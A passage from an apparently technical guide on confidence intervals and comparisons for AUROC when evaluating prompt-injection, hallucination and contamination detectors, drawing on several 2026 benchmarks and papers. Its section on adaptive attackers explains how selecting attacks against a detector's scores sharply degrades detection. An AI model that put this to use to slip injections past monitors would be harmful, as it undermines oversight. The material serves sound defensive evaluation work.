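A detector may also do well on a benchmark because its developers trained it on similar material. Liu's comparison of detectors shows how much results can depend on the benchmark. These are the shares of injections that four of the detectors caught, with the threshold set to flag 1% of benign inputs on each benchmark:

| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
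|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

PIGuard's 95% interval is 93.1% to 96.1% on BIPIA and 0.0% to 4.4% on AgentDojo. Its AUROC is 0.99 on BIPIA and 0.83 on AgentDojo. Each interval may be valid for inputs like those in its own benchmark, but neither can be used to predict the other.

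Rankings transferred poorly too. Liu measured agreement between benchmarks with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, −1 if one reverses the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Across the fifteen detectors, τ was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, 0.28 between AgentDojo and τ-bench, and 0.31 between BIPIA and τ-bench. A value of 0.01 means that about half the pairs of detectors are in the opposite order on the second benchmark. False-positive rates on harmless tool outputs were more consistent, with a τ of 0.67 between AgentDojo and τ-bench.

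PIGuard's published training data help explain its BIPIA score. They include 1,116 BIPIA inputs, with 65 of the 75 text attacks in BIPIA's training half. The 95.1% comes only from attacks in the test half, none of which appear in the training data. Including the training half raises the figure only to 97.9%. Removing exact copies of attacks therefore left most of the advantage in place, because the attacks in both halves share a style and appear in the same kinds of emails, tables and code. The training data also contain 31% of BIPIA's clean emails, so PIGuard had trained on some of the text surrounding the attacks.

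Retraining PIGuard with new seeds or resampling BIPIA's rows would preserve this advantage. Finding it required searching the training data, which developers often do not publish. Only two of the fifteen detectors had enough public data for Liu to examine. The search found only word-for-word copies, so the true overlap could be larger.

Liu argues that the form of the training inputs matters more than the wording of the attacks. PIGuard's training data contain 53 of the 62 attacks used in the τ-bench set, but as short prompts instead of text inside tool outputs. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing these 53 attacks and 55.8% of those containing the nine missing from its training data. Horizon-Labs, whose developers trained it on agent-style inputs, scored highest on both agent benchmarks, although Liu found no overlap between the benchmarks and its training data.

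The comparison of familiar and unfamiliar attacks is suggestive, but it has the same weakness as the scrambled banners. Nine attacks are few, and if some are much easier to detect than others, a moderate benefit from having seen an attack before remains possible. The evidence that PIGuard's BIPIA score depends on BIPIA-like training data is stronger because the gap between benchmarks is large.

### New attack types and changed inputs

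Even without overlap, a benchmark's results may not apply to new attacks. All of AgentDojo's injections tell the agent to take an action, such as sending money. BIPIA also has injections that ask for an unrelated but harmless task. PIGuard caught 93% of these, the next best detector caught 39%, and every other detector or judge caught at most 20%. Resampling the AgentDojo rows could not reveal this weakness, because AgentDojo has no attacks of that type.

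Smaller changes, such as new attack templates or a different output format, can also affect results. Liu built a second AgentDojo set with five other attack templates in the same simulated environments. The Qwen judge caught 57.4% of injections in the first set (interval 52.5% to 62.7%) and 64.4% in the second. The new estimate falls outside the old interval, although the two intervals overlap slightly and chance may explain part of the change. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo outputs and kept only their values, the share of benign outputs that PIGuard flagged at the default threshold fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, while the share of attacks it caught barely changed.

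Reweighting to match the prevalence in deployment does not correct for such changes. Testing on several separately built benchmarks is more informative if researchers report a result for each one. Pooling the rows into one AUROC would hide the differences between benchmarks and give a narrower interval.

### Attackers who adapt

So far we have assumed that attacks don't depend on the detector. Once the detector is deployed, an attacker may try several versions of an attack and keep the ones that get through. The population of positives then depends on the detector and can change after every update, so a sample collected beforehand no longer represents it.

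Even simple selection by an attacker can greatly lower AUROC. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.90, and its scores are normally distributed with equal variance in the two classes. An attacker who can see the scores makes ten independent attempts and uses the one with the lowest score. The AUROC for these selected attacks is about 0.60. Real attempts are seldom independent, which weakens the effect, but a determined attacker can make more than ten and learn from each one. The original interval could have been as narrow as 0.89 to 0.91, and it would not have reflected this drop.

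Liu describes the detection rates as upper bounds because all the attacks came from published benchmarks and nobody had adapted them to the detectors. This does not affect the false-positive rates, which depend only on benign inputs. Li, Fan and Zhuang also exclude adaptive attacks and expect that someone with access to their probe's weights could defeat it.

Benchmark builders can include attacks developed against a particular detector. A bootstrap interval for these rows is still meaningful, but only for attacks produced by the same search method with the same effort. A stronger search could lower the AUROC further. These rows also don't allow a fair comparison with a second detector, because the search selected them for fooling the first.

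## Small benchmarks: interval width, comparisons and reporting

A benchmark can be too small to answer its users' questions even if its labels are correct, its rows are independent and it has no shortcuts. Many safety benchmarks have only a few dozen positives. Their builders can estimate the width of the confidence interval before they write any rows.

### How wide the intervals are

The table gives the standard error of AUROC for equal numbers of positives and negatives, calculated from the Hanley–McNeil formula with exponential scores. The last column gives a 95% interval around an AUROC of 0.90, computed on the logit scale.

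| Rows per class | AUROC 0.70 | AUROC 0.80 | AUROC 0.90 | AUROC 0.95 | Interval around 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.119 | 0.102 | 0.074 | 0.053 | 0.64 to 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.083 | 0.071 | 0.051 | 0.036 | 0.75 to 0.96 |
| 30 | 0.068 | 0.058 | 0.042 | 0.030 | 0.78 to 0.96 |
| 50 | 0.052 | 0.045 | 0.032 | 0.023 | 0.82 to 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.037 | 0.031 | 0.023 | 0.016 | 0.85 to 0.94 |
| 200 | 0.026 | 0.022 | 0.016 | 0.011 | 0.86 to 0.93 |
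| 1,000 | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.89 to 0.91 |

With ten rows per class, an AUROC of 0.90 could come from a mediocre detector or a nearly perfect one. With 30 per class, an AUROC of 0.80 has a margin of about ±0.11. Even with 1,000 per class, the third decimal place means very little.

### Choosing a size in advance

The same formula gives the number of rows needed for a chosen margin, meaning 1.96 standard errors. With equal classes, the number per class is approximately

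(1.96 / margin)² × [(Q₁ − θ²) + (Q₂ − θ²)].

The bracketed expression is 0.051 at an AUROC of 0.90 and 0.098 at 0.80. The next table uses the full formula. Its last two columns show how many positives a benchmark would need if negatives were unlimited.

| Margin | Rows per class, AUROC 0.80 | Rows per class, AUROC 0.90 | Positives with unlimited negatives, AUROC 0.80 | Positives with unlimited negatives, AUROC 0.90 |
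|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.10 | 39 | 21 | 28 | 17 |
| ±0.05 | 151 | 79 | 110 | 66 |
| ±0.02 | 940 | 489 | 683 | 410 |

At an AUROC of 0.90, unlimited negatives reduce the number of positives needed for a margin of ±0.05 only from 79 to 66. The last two columns depend heavily on the assumed score distributions. With two normal distributions of equal spread, about 35 positives would be enough instead of 66.

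A lower AUROC requires more rows. Builders seldom know the AUROC beforehand, so it is safer to plan for the lowest value they consider plausible. The table's row counts are for independent rows, so if attacks share templates, the builder should multiply the number of attacks by the design effect.

### Seven test sets, from 1,966 rows to 33

Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, compared 16 methods for detecting hallucinations, which are fluent but false or unsupported answers from language models. The positives are answers that a language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged to be hallucinated after comparing them with reference answers. For ten detectors on seven test sets, the paper gives 95% intervals from 1,000 stratified replicates. These are the results for MIND, a classifier that uses the answering model's internal activations:

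| Test set | Rows | AUROC | 95% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval-QA | 1,966 | 0.866 | 0.840 to 0.890 | 0.05 |
| TriviaQA | 1,964 | 0.860 | 0.846 to 0.876 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | 996 | 0.766 | 0.727 to 0.801 | 0.07 |
| XSum | 200 | 0.594 | 0.517 to 0.670 | 0.15 |
| TruthfulQA | 154 | 0.753 | 0.675 to 0.823 | 0.15 |
| SVAMP | 140 | 0.797 | 0.694 to 0.886 | 0.19 |
| HumanEval | 33 | 0.678 | 0.448 to 0.865 | 0.42 |

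The first two test sets have almost the same number of rows, but one interval is 1.7 times as wide as the other, probably because HaluEval-QA has a much smaller minority class. The paper gives only the total number of rows, so readers cannot check this directly.

The class sizes for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, can be worked out from its ten published AUROCs. An AUROC is the number of positive–negative pairs ranked correctly, counting ties as half, divided by the total number of such pairs (positives × negatives). Only a split of the 33 rows into 23 and 10 fits all ten values, so the interval depends largely on the ten answers in the smaller class.

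On TriviaQA, asking the language model to state its confidence gives an AUROC of 0.743, with an interval from 0.723 to 0.763, so MIND is clearly better on questions of this kind. On TruthfulQA, MIND and two other classifiers of internal activations score between 0.740 and 0.753, but each interval is about 0.15 wide, so we cannot tell which of the three is best. On SVAMP, a set of arithmetic problems, the top detector beats MIND by 0.0002.

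Some of the lowest AUROCs may also be too high. None of the paper's AUROCs is below 0.50, and Li and colleagues choose the direction of each detector's scores using the full test set, so they may be reversing any detector that would otherwise score below chance. On the 33 HumanEval rows, a useless detector would then have an average AUROC of about 0.59. Setting the direction from the detector's definition, or on validation rows, avoids this bias.

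Small test sets also affect the paper's overall averages, which give each of the 17 datasets equal weight. For MIND, the HumanEval rows alone contribute a standard error of about 0.006 to the overall average. On the same language model, methods that use output probabilities average 0.665 and methods that use internal activations average 0.659. This 0.006 gap is too small to rank the two families. Li and colleagues describe it only as slight, and they warn that their intervals are not formal tests of differences between detectors.

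### Thirty problems against thirty

*LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak et al., 2026) tested ways to detect whether a language model saw a benchmark problem during reinforcement learning. For each model, it used 30 mathematics problems from the model's training data as positives and 30 problems from a 2026 competition as negatives. It computed percentile intervals from 10,000 stratified replicates for one model, Eurus.

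After one more round of training, an existing method called Self-Critique had an AUROC of 0.679 on Eurus, with an interval from 0.519 to 0.825. After a second round, it had an AUROC of 0.704, with an interval from 0.546 to 0.849. The method seems to do better than chance, but it could be anywhere from almost useless to fairly good. The change between rounds is far too small to interpret.

The paper's main results list both 0.58 and 0.78 for the same method after the same two rounds. Both values lie inside the intervals, but if they differ because the model's answers were generated again, the difference reflects variation between runs, which resampling stored scores does not measure.

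Detection rates at a fixed false-positive rate are even less certain. With 30 negatives, a 5% limit allows only one false alarm, so the second-highest negative score sets the threshold. After the second round, Self-Critique combined with the new LaRA score detected 23.1% of the training problems, with an interval from 0% to 92%. Gwak and colleagues rightly warn against interpreting small differences in these rates.

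They also say that their main AUROC findings are unchanged and that the combined method still has the highest AUROC after the second round. But a bootstrap never changes the order of the original estimates. To find out whether that order could be due to chance, they would need intervals for the differences between methods.

### Comparing two detectors on the same rows

When two detectors score the same rows, a paired bootstrap gives an interval for the difference between their AUROCs:

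1. Store both detectors' scores for every row.
2. Draw one set of rows with replacement.
3. Compute both AUROCs on those rows and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then read the interval off the differences.

If a replicate contains unusually easy rows, both AUROCs tend to rise, and most of that change cancels in the subtraction. With standard errors SE₁ and SE₂, and a correlation r between the two AUROCs across samples of rows,

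SE² of the difference = SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂.

Suppose both standard errors are 0.058, the value for an AUROC of 0.80 with 30 rows per class.

| Correlation between the AUROCs | Margin for the difference |
|---|---|
| 0 (or pairing ignored) | ±0.16 |
| 0.3 | ±0.13 |
| 0.5 | ±0.11 |
| 0.8 | ±0.07 |
| 0.95 | ±0.04 |

Two probes on the same activations may have highly correlated AUROCs, while a probe and a word-frequency classifier may not. To calculate the paired standard error without resampling, the researcher can subtract one detector's DeLong component from the other's in each row, then apply the usual variance formula to the differences.

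In the ten-row example, with the order P P N P N N P N N N, a second detector that swaps only ranks 6 and 7 has an AUROC of 0.875 instead of 0.833. The components differ in two rows, by 1/6 for the positive and 1/4 for the negative. The paired standard error of the difference is 0.059, compared with 0.186 if the two AUROCs were independent. The difference of 0.042 is still smaller than its paired standard error.

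In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) used a paired bootstrap to test whether a language model can usefully check its own answers. Phalod asked models multiple-choice questions and compared two confidence scores for each answer. One was the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, converted to a probability over the options. The other was the probability the model gave to "True" when asked whether its answer was correct. Phalod resampled the questions 2,000 times and recomputed the difference in AUROC between the two scores, discarding replicates in which every answer was correct or every answer was wrong.

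A third score, based on the total log-probability, sometimes selects a different answer, so the same question can have a different label. Resampling the questions still keeps the comparison paired, but the difference in AUROC now reflects both how well each score ranks answers and which answers it ranks. Phalod limits the paired interval to the two scores that share the same answers and labels.

LaRA's headline result needs the same kind of analysis. On the model LIMR, the LaRA score had an AUROC of 0.80, and the best existing method, which uses the probability the model assigns to the text, had 0.73. If the two AUROCs had a correlation of 0.8, the margin of error on this 0.07 gap would be about as large as the gap itself. But Gwak and colleagues report an absolute correlation of only 0.29 between the two scores. If the AUROCs have a similar correlation, the margin is about ±0.14, and the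 existing method could easily be better.

The two methods may have been evaluated on different rows. At the initial checkpoints, the published detection rates for the existing methods are multiples of 1/30, while those for the LaRA score fit multiples of 1/26. This suggests four training problems had no LaRA score. A paired comparison should exclude such rows for both detectors and include a count of the rows omitted.

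The number of rows a benchmark needs for comparing two detectors depends on the AUROC difference it is meant to detect. For a 95% interval on the difference to have an 80% chance of excluding zero, the true difference must be about 2.8 times the standard error of its estimate. With 30 rows per class, AUROCs near 0.80 and a correlation of 0.8 between the two AUROC estimates, the true difference must be about 0.10. Detecting a difference of 0.03 under the same assumptions takes about 340 rows per class.

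### Overlapping intervals and "within noise"

Two detectors' separate intervals can overlap even when the interval for their difference excludes zero, so checking for overlap, as readers often do, can miss a difference. Suppose two detectors have AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.84 on the same rows, each with a standard error of about 0.058. Their intervals run from 0.65 to 0.87 and from 0.73 to 0.95. If the correlation between the two AUROC estimates is 0.8, the interval for the difference runs from about 0.01 to 0.15.

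Goehausen and Sousa (2026) use a different rule in *GATE AI*. They compare Gate, a detector of prompt injections and jailbreaks (attempts to bypass a model's safety training), with competitors on 16 public benchmarks. If a competitor's published score lies inside Gate's bootstrap interval, they call the result "within noise" and do not claim a win. Both have Constellation Network email addresses, and the report reads like a vendor's evaluation of its own product, so a rule that limits the vendor's claims is welcome. However, the rule treats the competitor's score as exact.

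The following table shows how often each of three rules would wrongly indicate a difference between two equally good detectors with the same standard error.

| A difference is declared if | Independent test rows | Same rows, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| the two intervals do not overlap | 0.6% | almost never |
| one estimate lies outside the other's interval | 17% | 0.2% |
| the interval for the difference excludes zero | 5% | 5% |

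The rule in the middle row produces too many false positives when the detectors were tested on separate test rows, but when they share test rows it is so strict that it misses many real differences. Only an interval for the difference has the intended error rate in both cases.

Goehausen and Sousa did not run the competitors themselves, so they had no row scores from them to pair with their own. They explain that published results may use different dataset versions, splits and preprocessing. A researcher without a competitor's row scores can estimate the competitor's standard error from its published score and class sizes, then combine it with their own model's standard error as if the samples were independent. This doesn't correct for differences between the datasets.

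Gate had an F1 score of 0.845 on 400 rows of ilion-bench, but its competitors were tested on 380 rows. In a second analysis, Goehausen and Sousa tried to account for this difference by repeatedly drawing 380 of Gate's 400 rows, which gave an interval from 0.837 to 0.854. Lakera Guard, a commercial competitor, scored 0.809, well below this interval.

The interval is too narrow if, as its width suggests, they drew the rows without replacement. Each subsample would then contain 380 of the same 400 rows, so the score would vary little between subsamples. The standard error would be only √(1 − 380/400), or about 0.22, times its correct size. Correcting for this gives an interval from about 0.806 to 0.88. Lakera's 0.809 falls just inside, so under the report's own rule, this win would become "within noise".

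### The best of many detectors

Comparing many detectors makes false differences more likely. Ten detectors give 45 pairs. If all ten are equally good, with equal standard errors and correlations, the chance that at least one of the 45 paired intervals excludes zero is about 60%. The pair most likely to show such a difference is the highest and lowest scorers, which readers are also most likely to notice.

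Simultaneous intervals allow for this by covering all the differences at once. The bootstrap can provide them:

1. In each replicate, compute every detector's AUROC on the same drawn rows.
2. For each pair, measure how far the replicate's difference is from the original difference, in standard errors.
3. Record the largest of these distances.
4. Use the 95th percentile of the recorded distances in place of 1.96.

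For ten similar detectors, the multiplier is about 3.2. In the example with 30 rows per class and a correlation of 0.8, the margin for each difference grows from 0.07 to 0.12. Comparing one new detector with nine baselines involves only nine differences. A Bonferroni correction then divides the 5% error rate by nine and gives a margin of about 0.10. A researcher who names one main comparison before seeing the results can keep the margin of 0.07.

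Choosing the best detector by its score on the test rows also inflates that score, as it does when developers choose among checkpoints. Suppose ten equally good detectors are tested on a set the size of HumanEval, where each AUROC has a standard error of 0.10 and any two have a correlation of 0.5. The winner's AUROC will be about 0.11 too high on average.

In OpenHalDet, the detector with the highest AUROC on HumanEval asks the language model to grade its own answer. Its AUROC is 0.867 there but only 0.681 on MBPP, a second set of programming problems, where another detector leads. Part of the drop may come from differences between the problems, but some of it is probably selection bias from picking the highest score on HumanEval. Testing the detector on new rows would give an unbiased estimate of its AUROC.

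Selective comparisons can have a similar effect. For some benchmarks, Goehausen and Sousa add a second comparison, with Gate's threshold set to match a competitor's false-positive rate. They go down the list of competitors, starting with the best, until they reach one whose false-positive rate improves Gate's score. If none does, they leave the comparison out. On the deepset benchmark, Gate leads the best competitor by 2.8 points in the main comparison and a weaker competitor by 30.2 points in the added one. They disclose this selection rule, but an interval around either result would not account for it.

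### Whether small samples should have intervals at all

Confidence intervals are least reliable when there are few rows, as Kampf and colleagues found for DeLong's interval, yet small benchmarks seem to need them most because their estimates are the least certain. A reader who trusts the 95% label could be more misled than one who sees only a point estimate and the number of rows.

The objection is a good reason to choose the method carefully, for example by using the logit version of DeLong's interval. Small-sample intervals are usually too narrow, so if one includes 0.5, a better interval would most likely include it too. An interval with a lower end of 0.52 is weak evidence that the detector works, because a better interval could extend below 0.5.

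Reporting the interval is useful because the uncertainty exists either way, and most readers cannot work out in their heads that 30 rows per class means a margin of more than ±0.10. The exception is perfect separation, where the interval has zero width and a lower limit based on attacks the sample may have missed is more useful.

Methods for calculating accuracy intervals from small samples carry over only partly to AUROC. The number of correct answers among independent rows follows a binomial distribution whose only unknown is the true accuracy, so statisticians can calculate intervals that work well even with few rows. How much AUROC varies from sample to sample, however, depends on the full score distributions of both classes, which are hard to estimate from a few dozen rows.

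One exact method does carry over. A permutation test asks how often random relabelling of the rows would produce an AUROC at least as far from 0.5. It is valid for independent rows at any sample size, provided the hypothesis is that positives and negatives have the same score distribution. For scores without ties, the standard deviation of AUROC under that hypothesis is

√[(P + N + 1) / (12PN)].

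With 23 rows in one class and 10 in the other, the standard deviation of AUROC under chance is 0.111, so an AUROC must reach about 0.72 to differ from chance at the 5% level. On HumanEval, four of the ten detectors in OpenHalDet have bootstrap intervals entirely above 0.5. One of them, LN-Entropy, has an AUROC of 0.691 and an interval from 0.517 to 0.857, but its permutation p-value is about 0.09. A two-sided test also accounts for choosing the direction of the scores after seeing the results.

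For LaRA's 30 problems per class, the cutoff is about 0.65. At the initial checkpoints, the LaRA score's AUROC is above the cutoff for LIMR (0.80) but below it for Eurus (0.63) and Olmo (0.54). Even the LIMR result shows only that the two groups' scores differ, which could be because their problems came from different sources. Gwak and colleagues checked this with problems from shared sources and obtained AUROCs from 0.78 to 0.82 after one and two rounds of training on LIMR.

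A permutation test doesn't measure how good a detector is, so it is best used alongside an interval. If a class has fewer than about ten rows, listing its scores and DeLong components is probably more informative than either the test or the interval.

### A model caption

The papers in this section report much of what readers need. OpenHalDet states that the generated answers, labels and fitted detectors stayed fixed, but gives no class counts for its test sets. LaRA gives the class counts, the interval type and the number of replicates. Both fixed the random seed at 42, which makes the resampling reproducible but does not measure how much the AUROC would vary between seeds.

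A complete caption can still be short. This one describes an invented benchmark:

> The probe's AUROC on 60 attacks (20 templates with three attacks each) and 140 unrelated benign prompts is 0.87 (95% interval 0.77 to 0.94). We took percentile intervals from 10,000 bootstrap replicates, resampling whole attack templates and single benign prompts separately, so every replicate has 60 attacks and 140 benign prompts. We kept the probe's weights, the stored scores and the labels fixed. The probe's AUROC is 0.04 higher than the baseline's (95% interval −0.01 to 0.09, from the same replicates). We chose this comparison before testing. The intervals do not include variation between training seeds. Across five seeds, the probe's AUROC on these rows has a standard deviation of 0.012.

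For AUPRC, the caption should also give the prevalence and the method of calculating the area.
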